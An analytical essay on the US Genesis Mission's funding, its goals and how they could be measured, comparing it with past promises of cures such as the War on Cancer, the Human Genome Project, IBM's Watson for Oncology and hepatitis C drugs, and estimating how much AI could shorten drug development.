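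AI companies have been involved almost from the start. In December 2025, the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, according to Power Magazine. By November 2026, about 70 organizations had joined a related consortium and industry had pledged $2.5 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The pledged support includes computing, access to models, and tokens.

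### Rivalry came first and disease later

Trump's order begins with "a race for global technology dominance" in AI, compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, and ends its statement of purpose with America's "global strategic leadership". The order does not mention disease. In *The Genesis Mission*, the think tank CSIS supports the mission's high ambitions and also puts China first among its reasons, citing Chinese progress in scientific publishing, research facilities and AI tools for discovery.

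Disease became prominent eight months later, in July 2026, when the administration brought in more than 15 other agencies and announced new challenges. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 challenges. Four are grouped under longer, healthier lives, and they cover the causes of chronic disease, childhood cancer, drug discovery, and veterans' health. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, said that cancer patients "cannot afford to wait decades" for discoveries to reach them.

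The government added the argument from cures to the Genesis Mission after it had already justified the program by rivalry. Most of the original reasons for the program would still stand if AI turned out to be useless against cancer.

The Department of Energy's vocabulary has also moved closer to the companies'. In July it described the first projects as using AI. By October, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) was calling the technology "Super Intelligence", or SI. The projects include simulating a fusion device, designing microchips for use in space, and predicting how enzymes fold and function. These are mostly jobs for specialized models, and none requires superintelligence in the usual sense. A legislator who sees the term in a budget request should ask which system the department means.

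### How much of the money is new

The order came without a budget. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that within weeks the department announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at its own laboratories. The department later invited outside teams to compete for $293 million. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists the first 278 winners. The largest award, $60 million over three years, is for nuclear energy. In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million.

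The White House's figure of more than $5 billion is far larger, but much of it is money that agencies already had or expected. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that it would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The NIH counts $1.2 billion that it had committed in 2026 or planned for 2027 in areas "aligned to" the challenges. The Interior Department's $110 million (*Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission*) includes money from the 2025 fiscal year, which ended almost two months before Trump signed the order.

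The military's share is larger than the NIH's. Mark Skinner, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, reports that the Pentagon expects to commit more than $200 million from 2026 and $1.3 billion from 2027. If the $5 billion includes all of this, about 30% of it would come from the military.

As of late November 2026, Congress had not settled 2027 funding for Genesis. The administration had asked for $1.2 billion for a new DOE office of AI and quantum computing, partly to buy several AI supercomputers. The House left the office unfunded, and a Senate committee's draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work across three existing offices. The department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the mission, told Wilkinson that the mission is "limited by funding". He also wants a law that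 would make the program last beyond this administration, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

### What happens to ordinary research

The same budget request would cut the DOE's Office of Science, which pays for most of the department's basic research, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The office would lose $1.11 billion and the new AI office would gain $1.2 billion, so their combined funding would barely change. A footnote in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* attributes the AI money to unspent infrastructure funds, but the committee's staff described it as reallocated from the Office of Science.

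The request would cut biology most, reducing the department's biological and environmental research by 54%, from $854 million to $396 million. That program supported the Human Genome Project and pays for the laboratories that produce the kind of data the platform needs. The House would fund it at $800 million. Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

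The pattern extends beyond the DOE. On the day the White House announced the $5 billion, Kratsios told a House committee that total federal research funding was set to decline in 2027. When lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government was holding up, he said he did not know the details. Alder (2026), in *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*, found that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had initiated NSF grant terminations and that the White House had flagged some awards to cut.

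The NIH now attributes $1.2 billion over two years to its part of the Genesis mission. Far more was at stake in its ordinary budget in 2025, when the White House proposed a cut of about 40%, or roughly $20 billion a year. Congress refused the cut, which in a single year would have been more than 15 times the two-year Genesis amount.

The administration can argue that research has become less productive and that moving money to better tools is the right response. Kratsios told the committee that fewer grant applicants are proposing groundbreaking ideas. But AI needs data from experiments to learn from. Cutting biology funding to pay for computers makes sense only if biology is limited by computing power, and much of the evidence in the debate over cures suggests that the limit is missing data.

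Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, made a milder version of this criticism in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. He thinks Genesis should be one part of the federal research portfolio and cannot substitute for the agencies that fund the rest.

### How to measure a doubling of research productivity

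The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) promises to double the "productivity and impact" of American research within a decade. This is the mission's best-known goal, but it does not appear in the executive order issued the same day.

Productivity is output divided by input. In July the White House instead described the goal as doubling America's "R&D output", which is a different goal. Doubling both research spending and results would double output without changing productivity, while doubling productivity and cutting budgets by a fifth would raise output by only 60%.

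In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated research productivity by dividing the rate of technical progress by the research effort behind it. For the whole American economy, they measured progress by the growth in what the country produces from the same labor and capital, and found that research productivity had been halving about every 13 years.

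The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. If the trend continued, research productivity in ten years would be about 59% of today's level. "Doubling" could mean reaching twice today's level, which would be 3.4 times what the trend predicts, or twice what the trend predicts, which would be only 17% above today's level. Both definitions are defensible, and the department should pick one before the decade is over.

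This measure is also slow, since a discovery can take many years to affect the economy, and a recession can distort the figures in the meantime. Faster measures are easier to game. The executive order requires the department to report publications, among other results, each year, but AI can now draft a paper in minutes, so the number of papers could double without anyone learning more.

The Genesis Mission is meant to double the productivity of what Gil called the country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine" in Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Companies spend most of that trillion on their own research. Even if agencies spent the entire $5 billion in one year and doubled the productivity of every project it paid for, national R&D productivity would rise by only about 0.5%. The rest of the increase would have to come from other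 laboratories adopting the tools. But drug companies are buying AI anyway, so if their research improved, it would be hard to say how much credit the government deserved.

Gil has sometimes promised more. In February 2026 he spoke of research accelerating a hundredfold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). The two numbers can be consistent. If AI made half the work in a project 100 times faster and did not speed up the other half, the whole project would go about twice as fast.

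The NIH also has two versions of its own goal. In the NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026), Bhattacharya promised that within ten years the agency would halve the time a discovery takes to reach patients. The NIH web page *Bio Genesis Mission* gives the goal as doubling the pace of biomedical innovation within five to ten years. These goals differ, because halving the wait for each treatment would not by itself produce more treatments a year.

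Bhattacharya gave no figure for the current wait. The usual estimate is 17 years, but when Zoë Slote Morris and colleagues reviewed the research behind it in 2011, they found that studies had used different start and end points. If the wait is 17 years, the new one would be eight and a half. To show that within the ten years, the NIH would need discoveries made by about January 2028 to be reaching patients by July 2036. This test is demanding, and it is fair if the agency soon publishes its starting figure and its definition of a discovery. Bhattacharya acknowledged that promises of faster discovery through AI are not new and that skepticism about them is healthy.

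The DOE has better ways to evaluate the mission than waiting for a national statistic. Its call for projects drew the largest response in its history, so it must have turned away many good teams. It could hold a lottery for platform access among proposals near the cutoff, and after five years ask experts to compare the winners' and losers' results without knowing which teams had access. It can also set targets for single problems. The nuclear energy challenge already aims to build reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half.

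### Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments have made smaller or vaguer promises. Britain published an AI for Science Strategy in November 2025, backed by up to £137 million for data, computing, training and research. Its first mission is faster drug discovery, which gives medicine more prominence than the original Genesis order did. Britain can measure progress on this mission by how long a drug candidate takes to become ready for human trials, though that would not show whether the drugs work.

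The European Union started RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, the same month, with a €107 million pilot. RAISE is meant to pool computing, data and researchers now spread across many countries. The European Commission also aims to double the yearly AI spending of its main research program to more than €3 billion. Auditors can easily check this target, but spending the money would meet it even if the research produced nothing.

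China's State Council issued an "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 that puts science first among the areas it covers. The plan calls for scientific AI models, shared datasets and smarter research facilities. Its main numerical target, more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, measures use across the economy rather than discoveries.

The American headline figure is far larger than the British or European ones, but the comparison is unfair because the American figure includes a large amount of money that agencies had already planned to spend.

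### Whether the public should pay

The best argument for a public program is that it can supply what companies won't. Childhood cancer, for example, has hundreds of rare subtypes that each affect few children, so no single hospital sees enough cases to train a model, and no drug company can expect large sales. The health department plans to combine records from a national network of cancer centers and analyze them on DOE computers. It also wants AI to find new uses for existing drugs. Many of those are out of patent, so if a company paid for the trials, its competitors could sell the same drug.

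Public data can also outlast the program that paid for it. One of the October awards will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. The project focuses on crops and microbes, but medical researchers could also use such data, just as AlphaFold's makers used public protein data. This part of the mission addresses Javorsky's complaint about missing data, and people can support it even if they reject the race to superintelligence.

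The benefit depends on who can use the results. Trump's order directs the department to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, but it does not require open publication. A taxpayer-funded dataset would lose much of its value if only a few partners could use it.

One objection is that the mission subsidizes AI companies. The evidence so far is mixed. Companies lead only 19 of the first 278 projects, while universities lead 168, but companies make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. Companies have also pledged contributions. Google's is $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, according to the American Institute of Physics. These probably cost Google less than $40 million to provide, and scientists who build their work around them may have to pay full price later. New government supercomputers would also mean large orders for chipmakers. None of this makes the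 program a bad deal, but Congress should value such gifts at what they cost the giver.

The other main objection, weak evaluation, comes partly from people who want the mission to succeed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that the DOE should offer measurable results, and that Congress should insist on concrete goals and then support the program. The order matters because lawmakers have much more influence over the goals before they approve the money.

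## How earlier promises of imminent cures turned out

In September 1970, Congress unanimously passed a resolution calling for a national crusade to conquer cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday, according to *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (McKenzie, 1971), a briefing for members of Congress. That promise failed, as did later ones about the human genome and IBM's Watson system. A promise about hepatitis C came true, and the reasons for that success are as useful as the reasons for the failures.

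### A cure for the Bicentennial

The campaign took off in December 1969, when the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer addressed an advertisement to President Nixon, asking for more research money in the 1971 budget and proposing to beat cancer by the Bicentennial. The committee quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, who thought the country was very close to a cure and lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon. It also admitted in the advertisement that drugs could cure just four of about 200 types of cancer.

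A campaign memo, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, added an economic argument. It estimated that if the 300,000 Americans who died of cancer each year lived an average of three years longer, they would add at least $3 billion to the national product.

The campaigners got much of what they wanted. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the main federal funder of cancer research, had a budget of about $230 million in 1971. That May, Congress added $100 million for what Nixon called "an intensive campaign to find a cure for cancer" (Nixon, 1971, *Statement Urging Congressional Action To Implement a National Cancer Program*). In December he signed the National Cancer Act, which let the NCI send its budget straight to the president. People remember the law as the start of the "War on Cancer", though the Nixon Library's *War on Cancer* (2023) notes that neither the law nor the administration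 used that name.

Nixon was more careful than the campaigners. His *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971) warned that medical research is "notoriously unpredictable" and that the wait might be long. The public still took the 1976 Bicentennial as a deadline. In August 1975, NBC News told viewers there was "little tangible to show for the money", in a clip replayed by Retro Report. The cancer death rate in 1976 was slightly higher than in 1970.

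The moon landing was a poor model for curing cancer because NASA's engineers knew the physics they needed in 1961, while nobody in 1971 knew what made a cell cancerous. Congress had just given the NCI about $50 million more, mostly to look for cancer viruses, which scientists had found in animals but had not isolated from people. Viruses do cause some human cancers, including nearly all cervical cancer, but most cancers have other causes. In 1976, the year by which the campaigners had hoped to have a cure, Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and Peter Vogt reported in *Nature* that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus had originally come from the chicken's own cells. Their work helped establish that faults in the body's normal genes can drive cancer, a discovery that many modern cancer drugs are based on.

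### Ending suffering and death by 2015

In February 2003 the NCI's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, set a new goal "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015". He told The Cancer Letter, in *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003), that progress against cancer almost mimicked Moore's Law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, and that extrapolating from that progress was not unrealistic.

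His reasons resemble some now given in the AI debate. In an interview that May, titled *2015* (Miller, 2003), he compared knowledge of cancer to a penny that doubles every day and is worth over $5 million by day 30. As evidence of growth, he said the number of published cancer papers had risen from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. But at that rate the number doubles every nine years, so it would double only once more before his deadline.

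He also cited artificial intelligence and supercomputing, which he said researchers had already used to find signs of early ovarian cancer in patterns of proteins. Keith Baggerly and colleagues reanalyzed that work in 2004 and could not reproduce the patterns from one experiment to the next. They suspected that the patterns partly reflected differences in how laboratories had handled the samples.

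Von Eschenbach expected to eliminate some cancers and turn the rest into manageable conditions like diabetes, which he said was different from "curing" cancer. The distinction made his goal sound more modest, but it still meant that nobody would die of cancer.

The promise then appeared in requests for money. Von Eschenbach (2003) ended the introduction to the institute's budget proposal with "We will not fail!" According to *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*, Senator Arlen Specter asked in 2005 what it would take to reach the goal five years sooner, and the institute sent him an answer about funding. Robert Cook-Deegan, a historian of science, had told The Cancer Letter that the goal invited "regret in 2016". In 2015, 595,930 Americans died of cancer.

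It was at least the fourth such target. The results below come from federal death statistics, adjusted for age:

| Target | Set by | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquer cancer | Congress, 1970 | 1976 | Death rate slightly higher than in 1970 |
| Halve the 1980 death rate | NCI, 1980s | 2000 | Down about 4% |
| Halve the 1990 death rate | American Cancer Society, 1996 | 2015 | Down about 26% |
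| End suffering and death from cancer | NCI, 2003 | 2015 | Death rate down about 17% since 2003 |

The Cancer Letter reported that the institute stopped mentioning its target for 2000 well before that year, after critics accused it of promising too much.

### What happened to the cancer death rate

The long-run record is much better than the table suggests. In 1971 the US cancer death rate was 199 per 100,000 people. The rate peaked at 215 in 1991 and fell to 146 by 2019, according to UPI (2021). *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 141.4 for 2023, which is 29% below the 1971 rate and 34% below the peak. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) estimates that 4.8 million more people would have died if the rate had stayed at its peak. Annual deaths still rose, from about 335,000 in 1971 to 613,352 in 2023, because the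 population grew and aged.

Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010), in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*, found that by 2006, 35 years after the Act, the cancer death rate was only 11% below its 1970 level for men and 6% below for women. Since 2001 the rate has fallen by 1.5% a year, somewhat less than the 2% Amodei used in his essay. At 1.5% a year, the 95% fall he forecasts would take almost 200 years.

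Much of the credit belongs to people who stopped smoking or never started. Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*, used computer models of five common cancers to estimate how many people would have died if prevention, screening and treatment had not improved. The models put the number of deaths avoided at 5.94 million. Their figures imply the following shares:

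- **Less smoking:** about 57%, all of it from lung cancer.
- **Screening:** about 23%, mostly from finding colorectal cancer early or removing growths before they became cancer.
- **Better treatment:** about 20%, mostly for breast cancer, where it accounted for three quarters of the deaths avoided.

The models start before 1991 and compare the real world with an imagined one, so these shares don't apply to the 34% fall since 1991. The five cancers cause only 42% of American cancer deaths. The other cancers include blood cancers such as leukemia, for which drugs have improved a great deal, so treatment probably deserves more than 20% of the credit overall. The models also count treatment for lung cancer only from 2014.

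Treatment has improved for some of the worst diagnoses. Siegel and colleagues report that five-year survival from myeloma, a blood cancer, rose from 32% in the mid-1990s to 62% for recent patients. For melanoma that has spread to distant parts of the body, it rose from 16% to 35%. Survival figures can exaggerate progress, because a patient whose cancer is found two years earlier appears to survive two years longer even if she dies on the same day. But this effect is smaller for cancers that have already spread, so most of these gains are probably real.

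The 1971 Act therefore produced valuable results, but they came decades late, and the largest gain came from reduced smoking rather than a cure. The people who voted for the Act already had a good idea of where that gain would come from. McKenzie's briefing cites an expert panel's estimate that 15% of all cancer deaths would disappear if Americans stopped smoking.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA, began in 1990. The United States planned to spend about $3 billion on it over 15 years. Cancer was part of the case for the project from early on. In 1986 Renato Dulbecco, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist, argued in *Science* that cancer researchers needed the full sequence.

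On June 26, 2000, President Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome at the White House. He said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases", and that our children's children might know the word "cancer" only as the name of a constellation. Francis Collins, who led the American public effort, told reporters that genetic diagnosis of diseases would come within ten years and that treatments would start to follow perhaps five years later. In 2001 he and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted that by 2020 companies would be selling gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness.

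By then Congress had paid for most of the project, so the promises mainly helped win support for the work that followed. Congress was doubling the NIH's budget, and Celera, a company racing the public project to finish the sequence, had raised nearly $1 billion from investors that March.

Ten years later, Nicholas Wade reviewed the results in the *New York Times* under the headline "A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures". He described a study in which Nina Paynter and colleagues followed 19,000 women for 12 years to see whether 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease could predict who would get it. The variants did not improve on predictions based on ordinary risk factors, and family history was a better predictor. Collins himself wrote in *Nature* in 2010 that the effects on medicine had so far been modest. He added that people tend to overestimate what a new technology will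 do soon and underestimate what it will do later.

By the 25th anniversary in 2025, he looked partly right. In 2023 regulators approved Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease that switches off a control on fetal hemoglobin. Researchers had found that control by scanning many people's genomes. In May 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a gene-editing drug designed for his particular mutation, about six months after they started work on it. Eric Minikel and colleagues calculated in 2024 that drugs aimed at targets supported by genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as other drugs, a large advantage for any company that uses the data.

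When Bill Clinton announced the first survey of the human genome in 2000, he said doctors would increasingly be able to cure diseases like Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer. He also said it was conceivable that "our children's children will know the term cancer only as a constellation of stars." There is still no cure for Alzheimer's, Parkinson's or type 2 diabetes, and Clinton's eldest grandchild, born in 2014, is growing up while cancer is still a common disease.

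The main scientific reason is that common diseases are seldom caused by a single faulty gene. Hundreds or thousands of variants each change a person's risk slightly, and many lie outside genes, so finding one does not identify a protein for a drug to block. Sequencing improved faster than almost anyone had expected. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 two decades later. Medicine did not speed up nearly as much, because researchers still had to work out what the sequences meant and test drugs in people.

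### IBM's Watson for Oncology

In 2011 IBM's Watson, a computer system that answered questions in plain English, beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* IBM soon began adapting it to medicine. In October 2013 the company and MD Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Houston, announced a project "aimed at ending cancer, starting with leukemia", but gave no date. IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the system ranked possible treatments. IBM sold it to hospitals in several countries as a way to bring expert advice to places with few specialists. The company also spent about $4 billion buying health data and imaging businesses.

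Sloan Kettering's doctors trained Watson largely on invented patients and the treatments they themselves would choose, according to investigations by Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz for the health news site STAT in 2017 and 2018. For some cancers, only one or two doctors set the recommendations. The marketing had suggested that Watson had read the medical literature and learned from huge numbers of patients. In fact, it could at best imitate the doctors who trained it, and could not identify when a different treatment would have kept patients alive longer.

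Tests of the product had a similar weakness. At Manipal Hospital in Bangalore, the system agreed with the local specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. This is reassuring about safety, but it does not show that either the system or the specialists were right, and a system that always agreed with the specialists would add nothing to the care they provide.

In 2018, STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one case, the system suggested giving a man with lung cancer and heavy bleeding a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from a test, not the care of a real patient.

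The MD Anderson project had failed by then. Auditors from the University of Texas System reported in 2016 that the hospital had spent $62.1 million on it, including $39.2 million paid to IBM, and was not using the system to treat patients. The software did not work with the hospital's new electronic records. The auditors also criticized how managers had awarded and paid for the contracts, but said they were not judging the technology. The audit is therefore good evidence that the project was badly run, but weak evidence about what AI could do.

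In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and imaging businesses to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The companies did not disclose the price, which press reports put at just over $1 billion.

Today's models are far more capable than Watson and can read the messy doctors' notes that it couldn't interpret, so its failure is weak evidence about their intelligence. Watson's failure better illustrates the risk of selling a medical product before measuring whether it improves patients' health. MD Anderson and IBM could have measured this in a small trial costing much less than $62 million.

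### Hepatitis C, a promise kept

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly scars the liver and can cause liver cancer. In the 2000s, the standard treatment was up to 48 weeks of interferon injections and pills. It had miserable side effects and cured fewer than half of patients with the strain most common in the United States.

In November 2011 the drug company Gilead agreed to pay about $11 billion for Pharmasset, a small company with no products on the market. Gilead justified the price by telling investors that Pharmasset's main drug, a hepatitis C treatment later named sofosbuvir, could win its first approval in 2014. Three months later that forecast looked doubtful. In one small group of patients whose earlier treatment had failed, most relapsed after taking the drug, and Gilead's shares dropped 14% in a day. The company combined sofosbuvir with other drugs, and the FDA approved it in December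 2013, slightly earlier than forecast. In a 2014 trial by Nezam Afdhal and colleagues, 12 weeks of a daily pill containing sofosbuvir and a second drug cured 211 of 214 patients.

Several things made this possible. The disease has one cause, which scientists identified in 1989. The virus does not insert itself into a patient's DNA, so clearing it from the body ends the infection. In 1999, researchers learned to make parts of the virus copy themselves in human cells, which let chemists test thousands of compounds. Researchers could also tell quickly and reliably whether a treatment worked. If a blood test finds no virus 12 weeks after treatment ends, the infection almost never returns, so they did not have to wait decades to see which patients developed liver failure.

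Identifying the virus that causes AIDS has not been enough to produce a vaccine. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus and hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first small trial began in 1987, but 40 years after her announcement regulators had still not approved a vaccine. HIV is hard to vaccinate against because it mutates quickly and lies dormant in the DNA of long-lived cells. Drugs, a great success of a different kind, have made HIV a manageable condition for people who can get them.

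Gilead made its promise 22 years after the virus was discovered, when the drug had cured patients in early trials and entered phase 3. The company was predicting only the last two or three years of a long process.

Even this cure has not eliminated hepatitis C. Sofosbuvir initially cost $84,000 per patient in the United States. The World Health Organization estimated that about 50 million people still had the disease in 2022 and that about 242,000 died of it that year. Many of those infected did not know it.

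### Counting the promises fairly

These four promises are a biased sample, so counting three of them as failures does not mean the promise about AI has a one in four chance. People remember the War on Cancer and Watson because they disappointed so many people. Successful forecasts, such as Gilead's, are usually forgotten once the drug is in pharmacies, and Covid vaccines arrived sooner than many experts had predicted. A list of famous promises will therefore contain too many failures. Choosing hepatitis C because it succeeded only adds a bias in the other direction.

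The four cancer targets are a somewhat better sample, because they all concern the same disease and have a clear result. Still, four misses are weaker evidence than they seem. If each target had an even chance of success, independent of the others, all four would fail one time in 16. In fact the targets were not independent, because those set in 1996 and 2003 both ran until 2015.

A fair count has to include every promise made in a given period, whether or not it was kept. In 2003, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did this for individual discoveries. They searched leading science journals from 1979 to 1983 and found 101 papers whose authors said their finding had promise for treating or preventing disease. About 20 years later, 27 of the findings had led to a randomized trial, five (5%) to a licensed treatment, and only one to a treatment in wide use. These scientists had little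 reason to impress investors, and most of them didn't forecast dates, so the 5% figure mainly measures how rarely a promising finding becomes a licensed treatment within two decades.

Unlike these promises, Amodei's draws on thousands of research projects and does not need any particular one to succeed, which makes it more likely to come true. But it is also far more ambitious, since it requires finished treatments for several major diseases to reach nearly everyone. No earlier promise to end several major diseases within about ten years has come true on time, so a starting estimate of 5% seems generous for such a promise when nothing is known about the method.

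If the cancer death rate keeps falling by 1.5% a year, it will reach half its 1980 level in about 2043, more than four decades after the NCI's deadline of 2000. The target would then have proved achievable, but plans that depended on reaching it by 2000 would still have been mistaken. Research funding can still be a good investment if the results arrive 40 years late, but the argument for racing to advanced AI depends much more on the cures arriving soon.

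### Is AI different in kind?

Supporters of the promise can reply that none of these cases is a fair comparison. The War on Cancer gave human scientists more money, and the Genome Project gave them a new kind of data, whereas powerful AI would add millions of AI scientists. If that is right, the results of past efforts, made when scientific thinking was scarce, are weak evidence about what would happen if it became abundant.

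This is a good argument, and a long list of failures cannot refute it. But people who make such promises usually think their moment is special. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Future’s War on Cancer* (2011) traces the idea of a war on cancer back to the early 1900s. Farber had new drugs and the example of the moon landing, and von Eschenbach had genomics, supercomputers and an early form of AI. Both could point to real advances, so believing that a new technology changes everything is weak evidence that it does. A better test is whether the technology removes the obstacle that stopped the earlier efforts.

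In 1971 the obstacle was ignorance of how cancer works, and millions of capable AI researchers might well have shortened the time it took to learn. They might also help to explain what the many small genetic risks found since 2000 do inside the body. Better models have already solved some of Watson's problems. AI would have done much less to shorten the wait to see whether patients live longer, or the decades it took for a decline in smoking to reduce lung cancer deaths. According to the US Tobacco Atlas' *Smoking and lung cancer mortality rate trends in men and women*, the lung cancer death rate for men peaked in 1990, 26 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking prompted many people to quit.

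The defense therefore justifies an estimate above 5%, possibly well above for diseases that, like hepatitis C, have one known cause and a quick, reliable test for a cure. It justifies a much smaller increase for Alzheimer's, whose cause scientists still dispute and whose prevention trials may have to follow healthy people for years. Gilead could name a year because it had a drug in phase 3, whereas Amodei gave investors his deadline before most of Anthropic's own drug programs had reached human trials.

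## How much of the time to a cure better AI could remove

Finding a promising drug usually takes less time than testing it. Kazimi (2026), in *Evolving Drug Discovery*, estimates that discovery takes the first four years of a process that lasts a decade or more. He runs Nimbus Therapeutics, which uses AI to discover drugs, so he has no motive to play down that stage. Testing is not getting faster. The median length of clinical development was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). IQVIA (2026), which runs clinical trials and collects data on them, put it at 10 years in 2025.

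Most of the wait for a cure would therefore remain even if AI found the right molecule in an afternoon, unless it also changed clinical trials. Amodei and his critics disagree mainly about how much it could change them.

### Time, cost and odds at each stage

The times and pass rates below come from a 2021 report by the trade group BIO and two data companies. The report covered thousands of drug programs from 2011 to 2020. The costs are averages per drug tested, in 2013 dollars. They come from a 2016 study by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, who used confidential data from ten drug companies.

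| Stage | Average time | Drugs that pass | Average cost per drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | $25 million |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | $59 million |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | $255 million |
| FDA review | 1.3 years | 91% | Not estimated separately |

Multiplying the pass rates gives a drug entering phase 1 about an 8% chance of approval, and other estimates are closer to 10%. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate, largely because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug helps patients. Cancer drugs do worse than average. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a chance of less than 5% of passing all three phases, which take 10.8 years on average and cost $671 million, counting failures and the cost of capital.

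Failures also account for about 75% of the cost of developing a new drug, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* notes that estimates of the total cost range from $318 million to $2.8 billion, partly because researchers disagree about how to count the failures.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named the drug industry's long decline in productivity "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 80-fold.

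Over much of the same period, the industry's tools improved enormously. Scannell and colleagues estimated that a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as before, and that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster. They suggested several reasons why better tools had not helped. New drugs have to beat cheap old ones that already work well, regulators ask for more evidence after each safety scandal, and companies had spent too freely. They also thought the industry had relied too heavily on screening huge numbers of molecules against single proteins, which is fast but may predict little about what a drug will do in a patient.

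This history is a good reason to doubt that faster discovery alone will produce many more cures. But Eroom's law is about money rather than time, and the decline in productivity seems to have stopped around 2010. Scannell and others reported this in 2020 and credited it partly to better information for choosing targets, including genetics. The FDA approved an average of 25 new drugs a year from 2000 to 2010 and about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*. The agency approved 46 in 2025.

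### Making discovery ten times faster

Suppose a drug takes 5 years to reach its first trial and another 7.5 years to get through trials and review, for a total of 12.5 years. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, that stage takes half a year and the total falls to 8 years, so the whole process is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the first stage took no time, the total would be 7.5 years, and the process would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

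Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Here *p* is 0.4, because discovery takes 5 of the 12.5 years. With IQVIA's figure of 10 years for clinical development, *p* would be smaller and the speed-up would fall to 1.4.

Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at the drugmaker Novartis, suggested that AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline but that no algorithm can bypass human safety trials (Fortune, 2026).

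Four and a half years would still be a large saving, and many patients would live to benefit from it. But changes to trials could save as much. In the interview that Teslo criticized, Amodei suggested that trials might take one year. If he is right, the total in the example falls to 1.5 years, more than eight times as fast as today. His forecast therefore depends far more on the length of trials than on how fast AI can design molecules.

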